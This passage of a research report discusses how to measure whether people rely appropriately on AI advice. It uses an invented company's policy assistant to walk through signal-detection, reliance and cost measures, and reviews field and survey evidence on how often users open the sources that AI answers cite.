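Similarly, in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with the other. But people who saw explanations overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who saw none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

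The share of correct decisions also needs a baseline. In this test, an employee who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 80% of the time. Design A's users do worse than that, and design B's do only slightly better. The equivalent baseline in a hiring test is the success rate of candidates who submit the AI's own output, which Peh and colleagues call the "AI floor".

Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, suggest a similar practical measure, which is whether a person with the AI does better than either would alone. If staff without the assistant are right less than 80% of the time, B and C pass this test and A fails.

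### Sensitivity and readiness to accept

The last row of the table comes from signal-detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Applied to the policy assistant, the theory assumes that each answer gives the employee some impression of how sound it is, and that she accepts the answer if the impression is good enough. Right answers tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is her threshold for accepting an answer.

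*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas. Let *H* be the share of right answers accepted and *F* the share of wrong answers accepted. Then

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 70% into 0.52 and 90% into 1.28. Design A's d′ is therefore 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76.

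B has a higher d′ than A, although the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers is 20 points in both, because acceptance rates are harder to raise as they approach 100%. If the links had only made A's users readier to accept answers, raising their acceptance of right answers from 90% to 95% would have raised their acceptance of wrong ones from 70% to about 81%. It rose only to 75%. On this theory, B's users became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as readier to accept answers. Their criterion moved from −0.90 to −1.16, where a more negative value means a lower threshold for acceptance. C's criterion is −0.51, so its users were choosier than A's.

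This interpretation of B assumes that the two sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, which nobody can observe directly. It also depends on very few answers. The difference in d′ between A and B is 0.21, with a margin of error of about ±0.7 if every decision is independent. Decisions by the same employee usually aren't independent, so the true margin is wider.

The company would need about 1,250 wrong answers per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 70% to 75% in the share of wrong answers that users accept. It would need only 40 per version to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40%. A small test can therefore identify a feature as good as C, but it cannot determine whether B does slight harm.

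The formula also fails if someone accepts all the right answers or none of the wrong ones, because *z* is then infinite. The usual fix, for both right and wrong answers, is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 98%.

### What a first answer adds

An employee who accepts "five days" may have been persuaded by the assistant, or may have known it already. Acceptance rates count both as reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer, show them the advice and let them answer again. They then look only at cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, and calculate two measures:

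- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong and the AI right. It is the share in which she switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right and the AI wrong. It is the share in which she keeps her own answer.

Suppose that, before seeing the assistant's answers, staff in each version were right on 100 of the 160 questions it got right and 25 of the 40 it got wrong. The totals in the earlier table could then have come about like this:

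| | A: plain answer | B: links | C: quoted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 44 of 60 (73%) | 52 of 60 (87%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |
| RSR | 10 of 25 (40%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Both wrong at first, employee ends up right | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Schemmer and colleagues don't measure the cases in the last row because they regard them as collaboration, not reliance. For an assistant with sources, the company should count them, because an employee who guesses wrong and then gets a wrong answer can still find the right one in the quoted passage. New staff will often be in that position.

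RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases produced a higher RAIR than explanations based only on the features behind the advice, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. A participant who never disagrees with the AI has no score on either measure, because both would require dividing zero by zero. This will happen often when each participant answers only a few questions, so it is safer to pool the counts across participants.

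Results are difficult to compare between studies because researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, ten used overall rates of accepting right and wrong advice, and ten used Schemmer's approach. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

Even overreliance has several formulas. For design A, it is 70% as a share of all wrong answers and 60% as a share of the wrong answers on which the employee was right at first (15 of 25). A formula in the review's appendix divides by all initial disagreements, which gives 18% (15 of 85). A reader who sees one of these percentages without its counts could badly misjudge the design.

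For estimates, such as the jar estimates in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the figure also depends on how far a person must move their estimate towards the AI's for the change to count as reliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses the first answers to find out where decisions go wrong. In the invented test, staff and assistant disagree on 85 answers, and the assistant is right on 60 of those. Design A's users side with the assistant 59 times, so they rely on it about the right amount. But they side with it on some of the wrong answers, and make only 54 correct decisions, fewer than the 60 they would have made by siding with it every time.

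The framework separates these two kinds of loss. If the policy settles every question, an ideal user would get all 85 right. Someone who sided with the assistant 59 times, but always in the best cases, would get 84 right. Design A's users therefore lose one decision through how much they rely on the assistant and 30 through which answers they rely on. The losses are 8 and 16 for B, and 11 and 10 for C. C's users are much better at choosing which answers to rely on, and about half of their remaining loss comes from being too cautious.

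### The cost of each kind of error

Staff accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones with design B than with design A. B is the better design if accepting a wrong answer is less than four times as bad as rejecting a right one.

Suppose an employee who rejects a right answer spends 10 minutes asking the personnel office, and one who accepts a wrong answer causes 50 minutes of rework. Compared with A, B saves 80 minutes over the 200 answers but wastes 100, so it is slightly worse. If the wrong answers were about the dress code and accepting one wasted only 20 minutes, B would save 80 minutes and waste 40, so it would be better than A. C prevents 12 wrong acceptances, which saves 600 minutes of rework. Even if reading the passages took 20 seconds per answer, or 67 minutes in all, C would still be much better than A or B.

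The real error rate matters just as much. One answer in five was wrong in the test, but the assistant staff actually use may be right 95% of the time. If staff kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, the share of correct decisions would change as follows:

| Share of answers that are right | Accept everything | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
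| 95% | 95% | 87% | 91.5% | 88.5% |

With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, B leads to more correct decisions than C, and blind acceptance leads to more than either. The order changes again if rejecting a right answer wastes 10 minutes and accepting a wrong one wastes 50. Not counting reading time, 1,000 answers would then waste 1,950 minutes with C, 2,350 with B, 2,500 with blind acceptance and 2,700 with A. C is still the best choice, and B is now better than A. At this accuracy, B would be worse than A only if accepting a wrong answer were more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, and here it is 5 times as bad.

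The company should therefore set the costs before it sees the results, and recalculate them for the assistant's real accuracy. Otherwise someone who already likes B can choose whichever measure favours it.

### What a trust questionnaire adds

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and intention to believe agreed with the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But people who agree more often may be accepting more wrong advice. Scores also tended to be higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. A company that aimed to raise the score might therefore drop a feature that gets people to read the evidence.

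A trust survey can also miss a change in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a borderline result, and RSR did not change significantly. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

A questionnaire provides information that a log of decisions can't. Test participants have to use the assistant, but staff can ignore it. Asking participants whether they would use it again gives some warning that staff might do so. Comments can also explain a result, for instance if people rejected right answers because they couldn't find the evidence in a long passage.

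Asking the employee to estimate how often the assistant is right would be more useful than asking her to rate her trust on a seven-point scale. The company could ask, "Out of 100 answers like these, how many do you think are right?" and compare her reply with the true figure, which is 80 in this test. With a trust score of 5 out of 7, the company couldn't tell whether she trusts the assistant too much. Asking her how sure she is after each answer would also show whether she trusts wrong answers less.

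### Faults that distort a test

Many experiments show people far more errors than they would meet in real use. The AI in Schemmer's experiment was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right only half the time. This is an efficient way to study wrong advice and is reasonable for comparing acceptance rates, but participants may notice the errors and become warier than they would be at work. A company could run its main test with one wrong answer in five and a smaller test near the real error rate, although if that rate were 5%, it would take 800 answers to include 40 wrong ones.

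Screenshots, as in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, and written descriptions, as in Li and colleagues' surveys, give participants no source to open.

Most studies also observe people only once, and Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over repeated use. In a single session, people may open links because they are new, but a month later they may have stopped looking. To check for this, the company can invite the same staff back after a few weeks and give them new questions.

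The choice of participants also matters. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used lay people or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Schemmer's participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision, up to €1.92, on top of a fixed €5.83. A bonus that small gives people less reason to open a policy than the risk of losing a week's holiday does.

*Rel-A.I* (2024) uses a trivia game to try to make participants care about their decisions. They see only the start of an AI agent's reply before deciding whether to rely on it. They can reach a positive score only by relying on the agent when it is right, which gives them a reason to be selective, though points are a weak substitute for real consequences.

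Testing the company's own staff on questions they need answered is closer to real use, but staff may be unusually careful if they think their employer is grading them. The company should therefore promise to judge only the designs. It must also correct every wrong answer before the session ends, because someone who acted on one could lose her holiday.

### Judging outcomes or grounds

Most of these measures grade a decision by whether it turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* objects to this and favours grading the user's strategy instead. Its example is two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, even though nobody could have told the applications apart.

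The objection is weaker for the policy assistant, because the policy usually answers the question and the employee could have checked it. In any case, the test is meant to evaluate the design rather than the employee. If 28 errors get past staff using A and 16 get past staff using C, then C protects staff better, even if everyone who used A behaved reasonably.

The same paper has an example that is harder to rebut. Avery and Blake sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Without help, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see exactly when it is right. Both accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, so their reliance is perfect. Yet Avery gets only 82% of the pictures right and Blake 55%, because they still have to classify a picture themselves after rejecting the AI's answer. The company should therefore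 report how often users' final answers are correct, as well as their reliance.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, raise a different objection, that measures of behaviour do not show whether users have good grounds for accepting an answer. For example, two employees might accept the same correct answer about carried-over leave, one after reading section 4 and the other because the tidy link was impressive. Measures of behaviour would treat them alike, although only the first has good grounds. Karnatak and colleagues consider reliance warranted only if the system makes its limits clear, lets users inspect and contest its answers, and gives weight to users' own knowledge. They offer these conditions as principles, without a way to score them.

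A defender of outcome measures can reply that bad reasons for accepting an answer become visible over many answers. The employee who trusts tidy links will also accept wrong answers that have them, while the one who reads the policy will reject many of those. The gap between the two acceptance rates reflects this difference.

I find that reply convincing only when the test includes the right kinds of error.

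If every wrong answer in the test had a broken link, staff who accept any answer with a working link would look discerning, but they would later accept wrong answers whose links worked. Results over many answers are also of little use for assessing a single decision, which matters when someone has to justify one, such as a manager refusing a request for leave.

The company can easily collect some evidence of employees' reasons by asking them to mark the policy sentence that decided the matter. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) describes a more thorough method. Researchers split each task into three smaller facts, asked participants whether each was correct, and scored those judgements separately. For carried-over leave, the three facts could be the five-day limit, the March deadline and the manager's approval. An employee who gives the right final answer but is wrong about the approval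 has been lucky, and the design still needs work.

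## What users do with sources in everyday products

Once the policy assistant is in use, nobody marks the employee's decisions as right or wrong. The company has a log of what she clicked and perhaps a survey of what she thinks of the tool. Most public evidence on everyday use also consists of click logs and surveys, and it comes from search engines and general chatbots, not from workplace assistants.

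### What the company can observe

| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Click on a source | She opened the page | Why she opened it, and whether she found the relevant sentence |
| Hover over a citation | A preview appeared on her screen | Whether she meant to open it or read it |
| Time on a page | How long the page stayed open | Whether she was reading, lost or on the phone |
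| Correction or complaint | She noticed something wrong | All the errors nobody noticed |
| Survey answer | What she believes about her own habits | What she actually does |

None of these signals shows whether the assistant's answer was right. Without that, the company can't tell sensible reliance from overreliance.

### Hiding Google's summaries

The best evidence on clicks comes from a field experiment in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (preliminary draft, April 2026). The experiment had 1,065 people in the US install a browser extension in January and February 2026 and then use Google as they normally would for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed the AI summary from the results page and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's usual page. More than 95% of these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

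Google had a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people averaged 0.61 clicks to outside websites when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when they could see it. The share of searches with no outside click was 54% without the summary and 72% with it. On searches for which Google had no summary, the groups hardly differed, so the summaries almost certainly caused the drop. People made about as many searches whether or not the summaries were hidden.

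Nearly all of the drop came from summaries at the top of the page, where a summary reduced outside clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Summaries further down made no difference (0.69 and 0.68). Prominence may explain this, but Google decides where each summary goes and may put them lower for searches where people want a particular website anyway.

The drop in clicks may not mean that users check sources less often. Without a summary, people often have to open a page to get an answer, so many of the lost clicks were probably visits to find something out, not to verify it. The main measure also counts clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the page, so it doesn't separate clicks on the summary's sources from clicks on ordinary results. If visits to the company's leave policy fell by a third after the assistant's launch, that drop would be just as ambiguous.

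A missing click doesn't prove that trust was misplaced, because the answer may be right. Agarwal and Sen did not grade the summaries. In February 2026, Oumi judged 91% of Google's AI answers correct, though Google disputes the test questions. If the rate was similar in Agarwal and Sen's study, most people who read a summary and left had the right answer. Some of the others were badly misled, and researchers can't distinguish the two groups from a click log.

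After the two weeks, people in both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visits away from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. The ratings fit this conclusion, although people who have used Google for years may not change their opinion of it in two weeks. The ratings can at least reflect a large change, since they averaged around 3 in a third group, where the extension sent every search to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Many people in that group dropped out or found ways round the extension, so those who stayed were probably more tolerant.

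At the end, all three groups also reported about the same trust in AI-generated information, although the summaries had changed what people did on the page.

### Clicks on the summary's own sources

The usual figure for clicks on links inside AI summaries comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which analysed 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. They clicked on a source in the AI summary in 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

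The comparison between pages is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. In Pew's data, 53% of searches of ten words or more produced a summary, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. People who type a full question may want a fact rather than a website, unlike people who type "bbc".

The 1% figure is also uncertain. Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March. It collected at most three sources per summary, and 88% of summaries cited three or more, so it could have missed clicks on later sources. The true figure could be 2% or 3%, but these problems seem unlikely to have hidden a habit of regularly checking sources.

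Pew also reports a much lower click rate than Agarwal and Sen do. When the page had a summary, Pew found that people clicked a link in about 9% of visits, whereas Agarwal and Sen found at least one outside click in 28% of searches. Pew looked only at the next page a person visited, while Agarwal and Sen counted every outside click in a search. Agarwal and Sen's participants were also active desktop users, recruited through a website for paid studies. A company that compares its own click rate with a published one should first find out what the publisher counted.

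Low click rates are not peculiar to everyday use. Even the students whom Ouyang and Narechania asked to judge accuracy clicked on few references.

### What people say they do

Surveys suggest that users click far more often. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Of those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to its links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Half said they trusted such answers.

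The Reuters Institute describes these replies as broadly in line with web-tracking data, citing Pew's analysis, but the match seems weaker than that. If a third of people clicked on a source even half the time, the overall rate would be above 16%, whereas Pew's is 1%. The two studies cover different countries, and heavy searchers count for more in Pew's data, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap. More likely, people remember the times they clicked and forget the many times they didn't.

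The Reuters Institute has since repeated the survey in nine countries for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% a year earlier. The earlier survey covered only six countries, so the rise is approximate, but habits of checking clearly matter to more people than they did in 2025.

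Another Reuters Institute survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 4% of people in 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news, so a little under half of those users always or often click through.

In May 2025, before their experiment on confidence indicators, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month, asking whether and how they verified its answers. Of these, 94.7% said they did so some of the time, 3.9% never and 1.4% always. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common.

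The survey finding that 95% of people verify answers is consistent with people clicking on sources in only 1% of visits, because the first figure counts people and the second counts visits. If 100 people each read 100 answers and each open one source, the click rate is 1%, but all of them can truthfully say that they sometimes verify. The survey also counts checks that leave no click on a source, such as asking a friend.

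Still, the 94.7% is weak reassurance, because it includes both people who check one answer a year and people who check nine in ten. On a five-point agreement scale, people were close to the middle on whether they assume AI answers are accurate until proven otherwise (3.10) and on whether they check only what seems obviously false (3.12). Warren and colleagues also found that 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy. Experiments in which people accept most wrong answers give little support to that confidence.

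How often people say they verify AI output may depend as much on the wording of the question as on their habits. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, which draws on an online survey with mostly open-ended questions, found that 38% said they always verified, compared with 1.4% in the survey by Warren and colleagues. Another 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did. The 192 participants, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, were recruited through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, so they may have been unusually careful. But some who said they always verified also said they relied on AI summaries without question. The paper also cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

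### When people check, and where

The written answers in the German-language survey are more useful than the percentages. A quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer by the consequences an error would have for them. One participant was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would matter more, if they knew less about the subject, and if the answer seemed less logical. The first two conditions are close to the rule for checking derived from Liao's model. The third is a problem for the policy assistant, because "you can carry over five days" seems logical even when it leaves out the manager's approval.

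Watching people work gives better evidence of their habits than asking about them. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers as they used chatbots for half an hour on their own tasks and talked through what they were doing. The participants didn't know beforehand that the study was about verification.

Six of them put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. A log of the session would show no click on a source, although the user might check it weeks later. Much of the checking also took place outside the chatbot, in Google Scholar, digital libraries or the source paper itself, so the chatbot's log would not record it. One researcher copied "mind perception theory" from ChatGPT and searched the source for it without success, then found the passage by searching for "mind perception".

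Researchers sometimes opened sources to see whether the journal was respectable or the paper was relevant, rather than to check whether a claim was true. One researcher rejected a paper because the search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, and opening the link didn't correct the mistake.

Six participants also pointed out an inaccuracy and went on without checking further. One saw that the chatbot had named the wrong version of an AI model but decided that "it kind of doesn't matter because it amounts to the same thing". That was probably a sensible use of time, but a company that treated every uncorrected error as overreliance would count it as a failure.

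When researchers asked for summaries, they checked papers they already knew because something in the summary clashed with what they remembered. They often accepted summaries of papers they had never read. New staff at the imaginary company are in the same position with every policy, since they haven't read any of them before.

Users can also stop checking after one successful check. A participant who had previously received invented quotations checked one, found it more or less right, and didn't check the next two. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this a "state of trust". This is a single case, but a simple calculation suggests it could be common. If the policy assistant is right 95% of the time, an employee who carefully checks her first ten answers has a 60% chance of finding no errors. She might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and then miss an error in a later answer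 about carried-over leave.

### Why people who trust more say they click more

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Doubt about an answer is therefore probably not the main reason people click.

The institute offers two explanations. People who like an answer may click its links to learn more about the subject, not to check the answer. Or people who click may come to trust the answers because they see that the sources usually support them. The survey asked about clicking and trust at the same time, so it can't show which explanation is right.

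More mundane explanations are possible. People who distrust the summary may skip its links and scroll down to the ordinary results. People who trust AI answers may read more of them, and so remember more clicks and report clicking "often", even if they click links in a smaller share of the answers they read.

The browser experiment suggests that the survey replies may not reflect behaviour. When summaries were visible, people who had said at the start that they trusted AI-generated information made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks per search than the others. When summaries were hidden, the gap was only about 0.02, though this narrowing could be due to chance. The clicks were to any outside site, not only to the summary's sources, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Still, they seem to point in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to use either clicks or survey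 replies as a measure of trust. Laboratory results are also mixed. Links raised both trust and clicking in Li and Aral's experiment, but Ding's participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they had checked.

Trust in the cited source might also matter. AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) reports that users are more likely to accept an answer without clicking if they trust the source it cites. AOP has an interest in this result because it represents UK online publishers, who want AI companies to send them more visitors. The idea is still plausible for the policy assistant, because employees probably trust their own company's leave policy more than most sources.

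People say they click on sources out of both interest and doubt. In the survey on chatbots and news, 51% of chatbot users who clicked through said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot users were more likely than search users to click to verify the news or find out about its source. A click count doesn't show which clicks were made to check the information.

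### What to log instead

To find out whether staff act on wrong answers, the company should record each answer's text, the passages shown with it and the version of the policy it used. It should also record whether the employee saw the evidence before or after she acted, and what she did next. She might submit a leave request, rephrase her question, open the policy on the company's intranet or write to the personnel office. The last three may be ways of checking the answer without clicking a citation.

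The personnel office then has to grade a random sample of the answers, because grading only the ones that drew complaints would miss errors nobody noticed.

Suppose the company shows the full paragraph beside the answer instead of a link to section 4, and the office grades 1,000 answers from each version. The numbers are invented.

| | Link only | Paragraph beside the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened, all answers | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
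| Sources opened, right answers | 95 of 950 (10%) | 25 of 950 (3%) |
| Sources opened, wrong answers | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Right answers acted on | 760 of 950 (80%) | 760 of 950 (80%) |
| Wrong answers acted on | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

Staff now act on half as many wrong answers and just as many right ones, although their clicks on sources have fallen by more than half. A team that tracked only clicks might bring the old link back. Staff also choose better which answers to check. With the link alone, they opened sources equally often for right and wrong answers, so their clicks didn't show that they could tell which answers were doubtful.

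The company should assign the two versions at random, as Agarwal and Sen did, instead of comparing one month with the next. Questions about carried-over leave probably increase before the March deadline, and that alone could change the clicks and the errors. The company shouldn't plant wrong answers in the live assistant to speed up the test, since somebody would act on them.

Grading takes the most time. At three minutes each, 2,000 answers would take 100 hours. The office could grade more of the answers about leave and pay and fewer about the dress code, as long as it weights the results by how often staff ask about each topic. It can also use outcomes the company already records, such as leave requests that managers refuse because they break the policy. These reveal the errors that matter to staff, but they arrive late and miss people who never claimed days they were entitled to.

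To learn why employees open sources, the company could have the assistant ask a small random share of those who do whether they are checking the answer or looking for more detail. It could also ask some of those who don't whether they checked the answer elsewhere. These questions may prompt people to check, so the company should leave the employees it asked out of the main comparison.

A log like this would show who asked about parental leave, sick pay or notice periods, and employees who suspect that their manager can read it may stop asking. The company should tell staff what it records, remove names before anyone grades the answers, and keep the log away from managers. Otherwise, questions about sick pay might fall only because people are afraid to ask.
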